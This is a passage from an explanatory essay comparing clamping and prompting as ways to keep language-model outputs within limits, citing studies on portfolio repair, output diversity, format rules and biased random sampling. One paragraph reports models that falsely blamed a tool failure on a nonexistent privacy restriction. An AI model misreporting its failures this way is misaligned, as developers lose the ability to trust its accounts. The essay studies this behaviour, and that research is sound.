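| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 85.7% (0.048) | 61.9% (0.028) | 47.6% (0.000) |
| GPT-5 nano | 81.0% (0.110) | 81.0% (0.121) | 61.9% (0.072) |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 76.2% (0.119) | 57.1% (0.029) | 52.4% (0.028) |

After projection, all 189 portfolios satisfied every cap. The violation rates before projection can't be assumed typical of financial advice, because the scenarios were meant to provoke violations and none of the models is at the frontier. The rates are also imprecise because each setting had only 21 scenarios, and the 95% confidence interval for the best setting runs from 28% to 68%. The success of projection is more general, because it is mathematically guaranteed whenever some portfolio satisfies all the caps and the solver works.

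### Does a small correction preserve the model's intent?

Across all 189 drafts, the median correction distance (the square root of the summed squared changes in the funds' shares) was 0.066. Kukreja and colleagues take this as a sign that the repair typically preserves the intent of the original allocation. With 16 funds, a distance of 0.066 means moving between 5% and 13% of the money, which does seem modest.

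The pooled median correction of 0.066 counts 62 of the 189 drafts as zero because they needed no repair. Only about a quarter of the 127 drafts that the solver corrected had a correction below 0.066. The pooled median fairly describes the correction to a random draft, but it understates the typical correction to a draft that breaks the rules.

The size of the correction also varied widely by investor profile. It was often close to zero for aggressive investors, roughly 0.018 to 0.185 for moderate ones, and 0.220 to 0.462 for conservative ones. Every conservative draft broke a cap, and these 63 drafts account for half of all the repairs. A distance of 0.220 means moving at least 16% of the money, and 0.462 at least 33%. The three-fund example above, where a fifth of the savings changed funds, has a distance of 0.245.

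One draft of a conservative portfolio put 60% in AGG, a broad US bond fund, and divided the rest among four other funds. The concentration cap limits the sum of the squared shares to 0.12, which requires at least nine funds, so the solver had to add at least four that the model had left out. Another draft put everything in AGG. With a limit of 25% per fund, at least three quarters of the money had to go elsewhere, for a distance of 0.77 or more. Little of the draft's intent seems likely to survive that change, beyond a preference for bonds.

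Straight-line distance is also a crude measure of intent because it treats all funds as equally different from one another. Moving 10% of the money from AGG to a US Treasury fund gives the same distance as moving it to emerging-market stocks, though few investors would consider these changes equal. Astfalck and colleagues discuss alternatives, including one that scales each direction by how uncertain the original distribution is along it. A different measure can select a different "nearest" portfolio, so someone has to choose which measure to use.

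Kukreja and colleagues also compared sector totals before and after the repair, and found most points close to the line of no change. That is somewhat reassuring, but the comparison includes unrepaired drafts, which lie exactly on the line. They acknowledge that a large distance between the draft and the repaired version means the caps substantially overrode the draft, and suggest showing users the distance as a warning. They didn't test whether investors would recognize the repaired portfolios as what they had asked for.

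Preserving intent may not always be good here, because part of the "intent" was a bias the prompt introduced. Overall, the evidence supports the claim of light correction for aggressive investors but contradicts it for conservative ones.

### When the explanation no longer fits

The models in this test returned a short explanation with each portfolio, and the solver changed only the numbers. The explanation for the draft that put everything in AGG mentioned "a 100% allocation to AGG". After the repair, that phrase would appear next to a holding of at most 25%, and a reader could reasonably suspect a bug. Even an explanation that doesn't mention a figure still gives reasons for the draft portfolio rather than the repaired one.

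One remedy is to clamp earlier. If a model writes a score of 12, code can change it to 10 before the model writes its comment. The model then computes the comment's probabilities from text that contains a 10, so the comment will probably suit that score. But this can hide the correction from both the model and the reader, because the comment may give no hint that the original score was off the scale. If the score were clamped at the end, the reader could see that it contradicted the comment.

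The same thing happens whenever a corrected value goes into a later prompt. Kukreja and colleagues propose this for financial advisors that work over many turns, with each corrected portfolio becoming the starting point for the next proposal, but they didn't test it. From the second turn on, the drafts would no longer come from the original distribution, because part of the prompt would come from the solver. A system that shows a model its previous essay grades after clamping would show five times as many 10s as the model had given.

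Researchers have measured a drawback of learning from clamped values. In reinforcement learning, a program tries actions and learns from the rewards. Markgraf, Sawant and colleagues (2025), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning using Action Projection*, studied controllers with a filter that replaces each unsafe action with the nearest safe one. Many different unsafe actions become the same safe action and earn the same reward, an effect they call action aliasing. The program therefore gets no signal that an action slightly over the limit is better than one far over it.

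Markgraf and colleagues trained controllers on four tasks, including balancing a pendulum and a quadrotor. With one algorithm, several runs failed to converge when the filter was treated as part of the controller, but not when it was treated as part of the environment. Penalizing the controller in proportion to the size of each correction also helped on most tasks, because it restored the information lost when different actions were moved to the same boundary value. Anyone who trains a language model on clamped scores should probably record the size of each correction for the same reason.

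### The case for clamping

The best argument for clamping is that it always keeps a number within the set limits, which a prompt can't guarantee. When the number is used to control a machine or decide how much money to spend, that guarantee may matter far more than an accurate distribution.

Clamping is also fast. It takes almost no time for a single number, and the portfolio solver averaged about 60 milliseconds per draft. Rejection sampling needs five draws on average if only a fifth of answers are acceptable. It would have worked poorly for the conservative portfolios, where none of the 63 drafts passed.

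Finally, clamping can leave a complete record, as long as the software doesn't silently overwrite the original number. Kukreja and colleagues recommend logging the draft, the caps it broke, the repaired version and the distance between them. With this log, a developer can undo the clamping, flag the censored values or notice that a model has started to hit the limit more often. *Evaluating Bias and Noise Induced by the U.S. Census Bureau's Privacy Protection* (2023) uses a similar record to estimate the bias from the Census Bureau's repairs, by averaging the differences between the repaired counts and the noisy counts before repair.

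Clamping can be used alongside other methods. *LLM-Steered Power Allocation for Parallel QPSK-AWGN Channels* (Wadayama, 2026) describes a simulated radio system with eight channels that share limited transmission power. An operator writes a policy in plain English, such as minimizing power while keeping the data rate above a certain level. A language model reads the policy and the state of the channels, then proposes a priority for each channel and a total power budget. A conventional optimizer calculates how much power each channel gets.

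There are five layers of protection:

- The language model never sets the power of a channel directly, and the optimizer scales its own allocation down whenever the total exceeds the budget.
- Code changes negative priorities to zero, rescales them to sum to one and clamps the budget to a safe range.
- Smoothing averages each new proposal with the current setting, so one strange answer can't cause a sudden jump.
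- If the model fails or returns something unreadable, the system keeps the last valid settings.
- The model gives a reason for each decision, which a person can inspect.

When layers of correction run one after another, a later one can undo an earlier one, so only the last is sure to hold. The optimizer first raises any channel whose signal strength is below a small minimum up to that minimum, because a channel at exactly zero could never recover. It then checks the total, and scaling down to meet the budget can push a channel back below the minimum. The effect is negligible at Wadayama's settings, where the eight minimums together use 0.08 units of power out of 40.

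Smoothing also produces the mismatch between numbers and reasons. In one run the model proposed cutting the budget from 40 to 30 and explained why, but the smoothing rule set it to 35. The next prompt shows the processed settings and no history, so the model has no record of proposing 30. This did no obvious harm, as the budget settled at about 18 with the data rate near its target of 10 bits. The model can revise the budget every few steps, and nobody treats its budgets as a sample whose spread matters.

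Wadayama's experiments compare the whole system with the optimizer alone. They are good evidence that a language model can steer such a system within fixed limits, but because they don't remove the layers one at a time, we can't tell from them how much of the safety or performance comes from clamping.

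## What does an instruction in the prompt do to the distribution?

The best argument for prompting is that an instruction can affect the answer from the first token, while clamping changes the answer only after it is finished. Given the instruction "The score must be at most 10", a model can grade on a ten-point scale from the start and then write a comment that fits the grade. Clamping would move scores of 12 and 20 to 10, but the instruction doesn't, so there needn't be a point mass at 10.

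The conditional distribution $g$ also changes the probabilities of text that comes before a violation would occur, as it did with the first digit of the essay scores. Kim and colleagues note that if the word "malaria" is banned, sentences that begin with the risks of mosquitoes become less likely under $g$, but software that only blocks the word when it comes up leaves those beginnings as common as before. Cao and colleagues had a similar problem when they made sentences follow a grammar word by word, because the verb couldn't influence the subject before it, so they used a prompt to supply the verb in advance.

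Kim and colleagues also tested a method close to a clamp for text, in which the model doesn't anticipate the required word. Gemma-2B, a small language model from Google, wrote 29 tokens freely. If the word "amazing" hadn't appeared by then, the software added it as the 30th token. The resulting distribution was 6.06 nats from $g$. Gemma-2B rarely uses the word unprompted, so more than 99% of these texts would end with a forced "amazing". Texts that used the word naturally, which make up all of $g$, kept their original tiny share. A prompt can avoid concentrating the word at the end of the text, but it can concentrate it somewhere else.

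### Asking for the word "amazing"

The most direct test of prompting against $g$ used the same model and the same word. Without a prompt, about 0.23% of Gemma-2B's 30-token texts contained "amazing". Kim and colleagues drew about a million texts and kept the roughly 2,300 that had the word, which gave them a sample from $g$. They then tried prompts such as "Next sentence should contain 'amazing'", which sharply increased the share of texts with the word, and discarded the outputs that still lacked it. Every text in both sets therefore contained "amazing", so any difference between the sets came from the prompt.

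The table compares how repetitive each set was. Self-BLEU measures how many of a text's word sequences also occur in other texts from the same set, so a higher score means less variety. Semantic similarity compares numerical representations of the texts' meanings. The last column gives the scores for a version of the model that Kim and colleagues trained to imitate $g$.

| | Conditional, $g$ | Prompted | Trained |
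|---|---|---|---|
| Self-BLEU, two-word sequences | 0.315 | 0.438 | 0.342 |
| Self-BLEU, five-word sequences | 0.032 | 0.156 | 0.040 |
| Average semantic similarity | 0.365 | 0.488 | 0.372 |

The prompted texts had almost five times as much five-word overlap as the texts from $g$. The word "amazing" was also heavily concentrated near the beginning of the prompted texts, while it was spread fairly evenly through the texts from $g$. Kim and colleagues found the same shift with "restaurant" and "world".

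The wording of the prompts probably explains much of this. One was "A paragraph with 'amazing':", and another gave "Truly amazing." as an example. In an ordinary document, the text after such a line would tend to use the word early. One prompted sample began with "3 most amazing facts about marine animals" and then broke down into disconnected words.

### Asking for a happy ending

Kim and colleagues note that the distortion was particularly severe in the first experiment because the model had no other text to continue. In their second experiment, they used a version of GPT-2, an older and smaller model, that had been trained on short everyday stories. They gave it unhappy openings such as "My uncle couldn't afford health care. He got sick last year." The last sentence of the story had to score above 0.98 for joy on an automatic classifier. Only about one story in 200 met that threshold without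 a prompt.

Prompts such as "This is a happy ending story:" increased that share, but by less than in the first experiment. Kim and colleagues attribute the smaller increase to GPT-2's size. The prompts again reduced variety. Five-word overlap was 0.554 for the prompted stories and 0.337 for $g$, and semantic similarity was 0.956 and 0.876, respectively.

The rule applied only to the last sentence, but the prompt also changed the middle of the story. Prompted stories tended to turn cheerful earlier and more abruptly than stories from $g$. In one prompted story, the sentence right after the uncle's illness was "Luckily he got home healthy."

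### Compliance and distortion are separate quantities

One might hope to fix these problems by checking the prompted outputs and discarding the failures. Kim and colleagues prove an identity that shows why this isn't enough. Let $a'$ be the model's distribution under the new prompt, $Z'$ its acceptance rate, and $g'$ the distribution that remains after discarding failures. Then

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(g \,\|\, a') = D_{\mathrm{KL}}(g \,\|\, g') - \log Z'.$$

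The proof takes one substitution. Discarding failures gives $g'(y) = a'(y)\,b(y)/Z'$. Every output that $g$ can produce passes the test, so $a'(y) = Z'\,g'(y)$ for all of them, and

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(g \,\|\, a') = \sum_y g(y) \log \frac{g(y)}{Z'\,g'(y)} = D_{\mathrm{KL}}(g \,\|\, g') - \log Z'.$$

The term $-\log Z'$ measures how often outputs violate the constraint, and it is zero when every output satisfies it. The other term measures how far the distribution of outputs that satisfy the constraint is from $g$. A prompt can reduce one term and increase the other.

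Suppose the sentence about the limit leads the model to grade most essays 8. (The figures are again invented.)

| Score | 2 | 4 | 6 | 8 | 10 | 12 | 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompted, $a'$ | 0.06 | 0.12 | 0.18 | 0.54 | 0.06 | 0.04 | 0 |
| Prompted and filtered, $g'$ | 0.0625 | 0.125 | 0.1875 | 0.5625 | 0.0625 | 0 | 0 |
| Conditional, $g$ | 0.125 | 0.25 | 0.375 | 0.1875 | 0.0625 | 0 | 0 |

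Compliance rises from 80% to 96%, so the disobedience term falls from 0.223 nats to 0.041. But the distortion term rises from zero to 0.314, so the total rises from 0.223 nats to 0.355. By this measure, the model's distribution is further from $g$ with the limit in the prompt than without it.

Filtering removes the remaining 12s but multiplies all the allowed probabilities by the same number, so their ratios don't change. An 8 is still three times as likely as a 6, whereas under $g$ it would be half as likely. Rejection sampling from the prompted model has the same effect. Both methods produce the prompted model's conditional distribution, which differs from the original model's.

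The order of the two distributions also matters here. With $g$ first, the divergence is large when the prompted model rarely produces outputs that $g$ produces often, so it is sensitive to the loss of variety that Kim and colleagues observed.

Their remedy, called GUARD, trains the model to reduce the whole of $D_{\mathrm{KL}}(g \,\|\, a')$ and then filters what it writes. Training starts with texts from the prompted model that pass the test, because the original model produces so few. The model then repeatedly generates new texts, and each update gives the most weight to passing texts that are likely under $g$ but that the current model still produces too rarely. These updates correct the bias introduced by the prompt.

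For "amazing", this raised the acceptance rate about 180-fold, from 0.0023 to 0.416, and left the filtered outputs 0.633 nats from $g$. The total divergence fell from about 6.1 nats to 1.5. For happy endings, the acceptance rate rose about 60-fold, from 0.005 to 0.306, and the stories were almost as varied as those from $g$. So the model could obey the rule more often without losing much variety. But the method needs access to the model's weights and hundreds of thousands of samples for each rule, so most people who write prompts can't use it.

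### How far the GUARD results generalize

Both models in these experiments are small, old and not instruction-tuned, so they may well continue an instruction with something odd. A current chat model would almost certainly write a more coherent sentence, but it might still change the original odds. The studies of tuned models discussed below find many such shifts.

The original models also almost never satisfied the rules by chance. If 80% of essay scores already meet a limit, fewer scores need to change, but the prompt may still change more than those.

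Users may also not want samples from $g$. The trained model's texts, which approximate $g$, read like advertising copy. One invites the reader on "an amazing journey In Southern Uzbekistan", with an airport pickup. "Amazing" presumably tends to appear this way on the web, but someone who asks for a sentence containing the word may prefer something else. Likewise, someone who asks for one happy story may be glad that it turns cheerful early, and won't notice that a hundred such stories would resemble each other. The narrowing matters more to someone collecting a hundred stories as training data or to learn what people write.

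### Narrowing that comes before the instruction

Some of the lack of variety in prompted text exists before anyone adds an instruction. In *Do Large Language Models Capture the Diversity in their Training Data?*, Wu and Farnia (2026) tested three families of models whose training data is public. They gave each model the first three to five tokens of a passage and compared the next few tokens it wrote with the real ones. Their score can be read as the effective number of distinguishable continuations, after accounting for differences among the openings.

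For OLMo, the score was 339 for the training data, 297 for ordinary sampling and 219 for greedy decoding. The other two families, Pythia and GPT-Neo, scored about 8% below their training data with ordinary sampling. These continuations were only two to four tokens long, so the gap may differ in size for whole essays. Still, anyone who compares prompted outputs with human writing risks blaming the instruction for narrowing that was already present without it. Kim and colleagues avoided this by comparing prompted outputs with the same model's unprompted ones.

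The formatting around a prompt can also reduce the variety of a chat model's output. Software normally wraps a user's message in a template, with special markers that show who is speaking. *The Price of Format* (Yun, An and colleagues, 2025) tested five tuned models on the same instructions with and without the template, across nine tasks such as finishing stories and inventing news items. Variety was lower with the template in 41 of the 45 model-task combinations. In a test that requested a random news item 1,024 times, the plain instruction produced items about sport, health, politics and other topics, while the template version produced items overwhelmingly about science.

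Replacing the special markers with meaningless ones or using plain labels such as "user" and "assistant" helped only a little. Yun and colleagues suggest that the models had learned during tuning to associate this kind of layout with a narrow range of responses. They also found that the template made token choices more predictable from early in the response, which fits this explanation.

A template is part of the original distribution for nearly every chat model, not an added constraint, so a fair test of an added rule should keep the template the same before and after. Removing the template to gain variety also hurts performance. Yun and colleagues found that models did worse on math problems and on following instructions when the format used after tuning didn't match the one used during tuning.

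### Format rules that change the answer

Ideally, a request for a particular format would change only the format and not the content. Parikh (2026), in *Structured Output Collapses Answer Diversity Across 44 Language Models*, tested this by giving 44 models, including recent ones from the leading labs, 31 prompts that asked them to name things such as a tree, a color or a fruit. In one version the models replied with a single word, and in the other they had to reply in JSON, a format that programs use to exchange data. Comparing the JSON answers with $g$ would not be useful, because a model asked for one word almost never replies in JSON. Parikh instead compared the words that the models chose in each version.

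When the prompt was "Pick a word", "serendipity" made up 41% of the plain answers and 64% of the JSON ones, and the number of different words fell from 52 to 36. Across all 31 prompts, different models' answers became more alike in JSON, mainly because models changed which answer they favored. Each model repeated itself only slightly more, with the number of different answers per sample falling from 0.42 to 0.39. In 20 attempts per format, Claude Fable 5 never chose cerulean as its color in plain chat and always chose it in JSON. When asked for a fruit, GPT-5.6 Terra always answered "mango" in plain chat and "apple" in JSON.

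These figures aren't typical of every model and question. Only six of the 44 models individually showed a statistically significant shift, all toward the other models' answers, and in 28 of the 31 categories the most popular answer overall stayed the same. A request for square brackets around the answer had the opposite effect, making models slightly less alike. Parikh suspects that training models to call software tools explains much of the JSON effect, since JSON is the usual format for that, but can't separate this from the effect of pretraining.

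Parikh also tested software that enforces the JSON format during generation. Enforcement added only 0.03 bits to the shift, compared with 0.22 bits from the request in the prompt.

Asking for a shorter answer can change its content just as much. Garcia-Lorite and Merino (2026), in *A Distributional Framework for Behavioral Characterization and Risk Management*, asked Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite for the best music album ever. When the model could answer freely, it wrote a ranked list, usually with *Sgt. Pepper's Lonely Hearts Club Band* first and *The Dark Side of the Moon* around third or fourth. When they told it to name one album without explanation, it chose *The Dark Side of the Moon* instead 82% to 90% of the time, depending on the temperature.

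Even formatting rules can affect how varied a model's ideas are. In *Within-Model vs Between-Prompt Variability in Large Language Models for Creative Tasks* (2026), models suggested unusual uses for objects under ten different prompts. The prompt that banned titles and colons produced significantly less varied ideas than any other.

### Rules that shorten or weaken the answer

The strongest evidence of side effects comes from rules that should be very easy to follow. Baghaei Potraghloo, Azizi and colleagues (2026), in *One Token Away from Collapse*, asked seven tuned models for explanations and advice, and added rules such as "no commas" or "don't use the word 'the'". The models mostly obeyed, but they also wrote much less. In one example, Llama 3.1 8B's answer shrank from 685 tokens to 297.

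Baghaei Potraghloo and colleagues checked whether the shorter answers also lost content. A judge model that compared pairs of answers rated the constrained ones 17% to 48% less comprehensive on average, depending on the model that wrote them. Ten human raters, who didn't know which answers were constrained, found losses of a similar size for three of the models. In a smaller sample, the constrained answers kept only about half of the factual claims in the unconstrained ones. One of the more realistic rules, to skip openers such as "Certainly!", had one of the worst effects, cutting Qwen 2.5 7B's average answer from 448 words to 113.

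This complicates the best case for prompting, because the models do seem to adapt the whole answer to the rule, but the answer they plan is short and thin. A simple statistical model could predict much of the variation in answer length from a model's internal state just before it wrote the first token. The untuned versions of three of the models showed only small and inconsistent changes, so the effect seems to come from tuning. None of the seven models is at the frontier today, and newer ones may handle such rules better.

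Correcting the answer afterward worked much better. In one test, the models wrote freely and then rewrote their answers to satisfy the rule.

| Share of normal length kept | Rule in the prompt | Write freely, then rewrite |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 49% | 96% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 13% | 59% |
| Mistral 7B | 52% | 91% |

The rewriting prompt asked the models to stay comprehensive, which may account for some of the gain, and the test covered only ten questions and two rules. Still, the result is some evidence against the idea that prompts preserve a model's output and later corrections damage it. For commas, ordinary code could do even better, since deleting them from a finished answer would keep all the words, though some sentences would be clumsy.

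Instructions about length can also affect accuracy. Giskard, a Paris company that tests AI systems, varied the system prompt in its benchmark *Phare* (2025) to see how instructions influence factual answers. According to the researchers' account in DIGIT, requests to be brief made most of the models less reliable and, in the worst case, lowered resistance to hallucination (stating false things as fact) by 20%. The researchers suggest, as GovTech reports, that a short answer leaves no room to challenge a false assumption in the question.

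A small example from Garcia-Lorite and Merino fits this explanation. They asked Gemini to classify a borrower whose debt payments came to 40% of income, which was "medium risk" under the rules in the prompt. When they asked for a classification followed by an explanation, in some answers Gemini began with "High risk", worked through the figures and then corrected the classification. A rule that allows only the classification leaves no room for this correction.

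Short answers sometimes score better than long ones, partly because brevity affects the measurements as well as the answers. *Retrieval Augmented Generation Compositionality* (2026) had a model answer 50 questions from supplied documents and measured how many of its claims the documents supported. Answers limited to one short sentence scored higher than detailed ones. After an adjustment for length, the detailed answers scored higher, because the short ones had contained fewer claims to get wrong. These results don't contradict Giskard's, because they measure faithfulness to supplied documents, whereas Giskard's questions often relied on what the model remembered.

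The same instruction can affect some models much more than others. In *Brevity Constraints Reverse Performance Hierarchies in Language Models* (2026), an identical request to be brief shortened large models' answers by 60% and small models' by 15%. Comparing models under a length limit therefore partly measures how much the limit shortens each model's answers.

Longer lists of rules give this more chances to happen. *Air Traffic Control Using Large Language Models* (2026) compared nine models' radio messages with reference transcripts. Three light prompts each had an overlap score of around 0.244 out of 1. Adding strict rules about matters such as permitted radio frequencies and invented weather lowered the score to 0.216. Every prompt already included the basic conventions, so the extra rules mostly narrowed what the models could write.

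A rule in the prompt can even change how a model explains a failure. *Guardrails as Scapegoats* (2026) tested four models that used software tools, after a technical failure had prevented them from completing a request. Adding a sentence that told the models to "always prioritize user privacy and data security" made all four more likely to blame the failure on a privacy or security restriction that didn't exist. A developer who checked only whether the models protected private data would miss this.

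### Measuring the shift for a particular prompt

Most of these studies found less variety or less content after adding a rule, but a rule doesn't always have that effect. When Garcia-Lorite and Merino told Gemini "I don't like The Dark Side of the Moon", the album fell from 82% of answers to 4% at the highest temperature they used. In 300 runs without that sentence, the only other album had been *Abbey Road*, so $g$ would produce it nearly every time. The prompted model chose *Abbey Road* in 60% of 50 runs and spread another 36% over five albums that had never come up before. The prompt produced more variety than $g$ would, probably because the sentence was also a clue to the user's taste.

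The effect also depended on where the sentence was. Garcia-Lorite and Merino had put it in a separate message before the question. When they put it in the same message as the question, *The Dark Side of the Moon* never appeared in 300 runs, and the range of other albums shrank. Either result would be hard to predict from the sentence's wording, but both are easy to measure by running the prompt many times with and without the sentence. Fifty runs were enough to find the favorite album, but finding the rarer ones took several hundred.

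This kind of comparison measures how far a rule moves the distribution, not whether the move is an improvement. In *Do Your Guardrails Even Guard?*, Das Antar, Huan and Banovic test for improvement by comparing a model's answers with data that experts have approved. Their method randomly switches each instruction in a system prompt on and off, and uses KL divergence to find which combinations bring the distribution of answers closest to that of the approved data. It then estimates how often each instruction should be on. A value well above 0.5 means the instruction helps, and one well below 0.5 means it does harm.

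They tested the method on judging résumés and predicting whether offenders would reoffend, and included some decoy instructions that it should reject. With the instructions it selected, the models' predictions were closer to the expert data than with no instructions. Testing every combination takes a lot of computation, since ten instructions already make 1,024 combinations for each record, so they also offer the option of training a small neural network to stand in for the language model.

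The divergence in this method compares overall shares of answers. If experts and a prompted model each rated 30% of résumés as good, the divergence would be zero even if the model had chosen the wrong ones. A developer should therefore check individual answers too, for instance by looking at which essays changed score after adding the sentence about the limit to the prompt.

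## Can a prompt set the spread of outputs, by description or by example?

In simple tests, stating a range in the prompt nearly always keeps a number in bounds, but naming a distribution rarely produces that distribution. A developer who knows what spread of essay scores they want, whether from teachers' grades or from the conditional distribution $g$, could describe it in the prompt ("answer 6 in 37.5% of cases") or include example essays with grades in those proportions. Models respond to both, but usually not as the developer intended.

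### In range but bunched together

Coronado-Blázquez (2025), in *Deterministic or probabilistic?*, asked six models for a random number from 1 to 5, 1 to 10 or 1 to 100, in seven languages and at six temperatures. There were 100 separate calls per setting, or about 25,000 for each range. Only one answer fell outside the 1 to 5 range (a 9) and only one outside the 1 to 10 range (a 12). These counts exclude Phi-4 in Japanese because it wrote lists or passages about numbers instead of a single number.

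The answers inside the range were far from random. GPT-4o-mini, Phi-4 and Gemini 2.0 chose 7 about 80% of the time when picking a number between 1 and 10. The most common answers were 3 and 4 between 1 and 5, and included 37, 42, 47 and 73 between 1 and 100.

So a model can follow a rule every time and still have a heavily distorted output distribution. Suppose it answers 7 in 80% of cases and divides the rest evenly among the other nine allowed numbers. All its answers comply, but a uniform distribution diverges from the model's distribution by 1.15 nats.

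"A random number" doesn't strictly mean that every number should be equally likely. In *The Illusion of Stochasticity in LLMs*, Gu, De and colleagues (2026) removed this ambiguity by asking models to sample from a uniform distribution on a given set, or from a Gaussian (the bell curve). They made 1,024 independent calls per test and calculated a p-value, which is the probability that a perfect sampler would produce results at least as far from the target. For the digits 0 to 9, Gemini 3.0 Pro's p-value was below $10^{-300}$. The highest p-value in their main comparison of four models was about $10^{-42}$, for Gemini 3.0 Pro on the Gaussian.

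With a thousand samples, a tiny p-value can come from a bias too small to matter, so the size of the bias is more informative. Gu and colleagues measured it with a security game in which a model chose one of four servers to inspect. The prompt specified that each server should have an equal chance, so that an attacker couldn't exploit a pattern. Gemini 3.1 Pro chose server C 70.0% of the time, B 29.7%, A 0.2% and D 0.1%.

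An attacker who knows these frequencies can target the server inspected least often and succeed with probability $1 - \min_i p_i$, where $p_i$ is the chance that the model inspects server $i$. Under the uniform choice that the prompt requested, that probability is 75%. Against the three Gemini models, it was between 96.6% and 99.9%. Inspecting server C is a valid answer to any single request, so no check on individual outputs would catch the problem.

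Even the order of the options can change which ones models prefer. When Gu and colleagues listed the options as left, right, up, down and fire, models preferred "up". When they moved "up" and "down" to the front, models preferred "left" and "right". In both cases, the preferred options were near the middle of the list.

### Why a description isn't enough

Each call is independent, so the model has no access to its earlier answers, even if 600 of them were 7. The spread can only come from the probabilities within each call. To pick a digit uniformly, a model that answers immediately has to give each digit a probability of 0.10 when it writes one. If the model reasons first, the same randomness has to enter during the reasoning, which may already have determined the digit by the time the model answers.

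A model can understand a requested distribution and still fail to follow it. In the reasoning that Gu and colleagues examined, models described the target distribution correctly but then sampled from it badly. Hu and colleagues describe the same gap for a biased coin. A model told that the coin lands heads 70% of the time can repeat the figure, but its token probabilities don't match it.

The failure extends beyond uniform numbers. *Large Language Models Are Bad Dice Players* (Zhao, Du and Wang, 2026) tested 11 models on 15 distributions, with 1,000 separate calls for each. Ten models failed every statistical test, and the eleventh passed only the one that required answering 1 with probability 0.7 and 0 otherwise. On that task, six of the other models had an error of 0.31 or 0.32, about what a model would get by always answering 1.

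For a uniform number between 0 and 1, they measured error by the Wasserstein-1 distance, the average distance that probability has to move to match the target. A typical model was about 0.15 from the target. Always answering 0.5 would give a distance of 0.25, so these models were closer to the target than a constant answer, but not by much.

The results can be even further off when the random choice is part of a longer text. Zhao, Du and Wang had six models write descriptions of people wearing coats. Seven coat colors should have been equally common, but Llama 3.3 made 96% of the coats green. The heights should have averaged 169 cm with a standard deviation of 10 cm. The six models' averages were between 171 and 173 cm, but their standard deviations were only 0.9 to 5.6 cm.

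### Asking for many values at once

A model that writes a thousand numbers in one response can adjust later numbers to compensate for earlier ones, which helps somewhat. In tests by Zhao, Du and Wang, the best model passed 40% of the distributions this way, but the median was only 7%. For the uniform distribution, errors were as low as about 0.01.

The drawback is that the values depend on one another. Gu and colleagues found that Gemini 2.5 Pro produced sequences that repeated every ten values. Models also miscounted the numbers they had written, and the first number in each response was biased across repeated runs. When the values were generated in separate calls, each supplied with all the previous answers, the samples were fairly accurate uniform samples, but the model tended to avoid values close to its last answer. These flaws may not matter to someone who only needs a histogram with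 the right shape, but they would matter a great deal in the server game.

### Tuning and temperature

Part of the bias comes from tuning. Gu and colleagues turned off reasoning in two tuned models and compared their probabilities for the digits 0 to 9 with those of the untuned base versions. The tuned OLMo 3 model gave 69% to the digit 3 and 15% to 7, while the base version gave every digit between 6% and 14%. The KL divergence from the uniform distribution was 1.29 nats for the tuned model and 0.04 for the base model.

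The comparison rescaled the probabilities of the ten digits to sum to one, so it doesn't show how often the base model would have written something other than a digit. A base model may have a better spread among valid answers but produce fewer of them, so the result isn't enough reason for a developer to switch to one.

Raising the temperature has a similar drawback. It somewhat reduces the preference for 7, but Gu and colleagues found no temperature up to 10 at which the models they tested passed. The temperature applies to every token, including those that keep the output valid, so at very high temperatures the models increasingly failed to put their answer in the required format and sometimes wrote enormous numbers.

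Essay scoring is easier than any of these tasks because differences between the essays give the model reasons to vary its scores. When a model receives the same request for a random number many times, its answers vary only through sampling. A model could therefore produce a reasonable spread of essay scores even if it can't simulate rolling a die. The tests above apply more when the prompts are more alike, as when someone simulates many survey respondents from one short description.

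A model's preference for certain numbers could still influence its grades. *Mitigating Scoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge via Random Number Generation* (2026) measures this preference by having a model generate random numbers on the scoring scale under many differently worded prompts, then averaging the probability of each number. In one version, the grading instructions come before the request, because the preference may depend on the task. If a model strongly favors 8 when it has no essay to grade, some of the 8s in its real grades probably come from that preference.

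### Examples as evidence

The other option is to show the model what the outputs should look like. Models can pick up a task from a few worked examples in the prompt without any change to their weights, which is called in-context learning. Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *From Drift to Coherence*, trace one influential explanation to Xie and colleagues (2022). On this account, a model treats the examples as evidence about some hidden concept $\theta$, such as the grading standard, and then predicts accordingly:

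$$P(y \mid \text{examples}) = \sum_\theta P(y \mid \theta)\, P(\theta \mid \text{examples}).$$

To see what this implies for a bound, suppose a model initially assigns equal probability to two schools. One gives grades from 1 to 10 and the other from 1 to 20, with every grade equally likely within each school. (Real grades aren't uniform, but this keeps the arithmetic short.) The prompt contains three essays graded 4, 7 and 9. Each grade has probability 1/10 at the ten-point school and 1/20 at the other, so together they make the ten-point school $2^3 = 8$ times as likely as the other. Its probability rises from 1/2 to 8/9, and the chance that the next grade is above 10 falls from 25% to $\tfrac{1}{9} \times \tfrac{1}{2}$, or about 5.6%.

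Two more grades within the limit would reduce this chance to about 1.5%, but no number of examples would reduce it to zero, even for an ideal reasoner, because examples only imply a bound. They also carry information the developer may not have intended. If the possibilities had also included strict and lenient schools, the grades 4, 7 and 9 would have made the strictest schools less likely and changed the odds among the allowed scores. So examples, like a sentence about the limit, would lead an ideal Bayesian to $g$ only by coincidence.

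### Do models update like Bayesians?

One test of the account uses the martingale condition, which requires the expected value of a Bayesian's updated belief to equal the current belief (*Martingale Score*, 2025). If you can predict that new evidence will make you more confident, you should already be more confident.

The two schools satisfy this condition. Before any examples, the chance of a grade above 10 is 25%. If the first grade is above 10, it must come from the 20-point school, and the chance for the next grade rises to 1/2. Otherwise it falls to 1/6. The average is $0.25 \times \tfrac{1}{2} + 0.75 \times \tfrac{1}{6} = 0.25$, so the expected belief is unchanged.

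Falck and colleagues (2024) tested language models on simple artificial tasks of this sort and, according to Kim, Lee and colleagues, found violations of the martingale condition and concluded that the models aren't Bayesian in general. Kim, Lee and colleagues then had Llama 3.1 8B answer ordinary multiple-choice questions, each one repeatedly, with its own previous answers in view. Its average probabilities drifted over roughly the first five answers, which violates the condition, and then settled. Settling is necessary for Bayesian behavior but doesn't prove it, because a model could also settle by getting stuck in a pattern.

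They also reduced the early drift by drawing five answers from the model in separate ordinary calls and putting them in the prompt as a starting sequence. Because these answers come from the model's own distribution, they keep the model close to its original behavior. A developer could try something similar for a bound by sampling scores without the limit, discarding those above 10 and using the rest as examples. The examples would at least come from $g$. Kim, Lee and colleagues didn't test this, and with only a few examples the proportions would be very rough.

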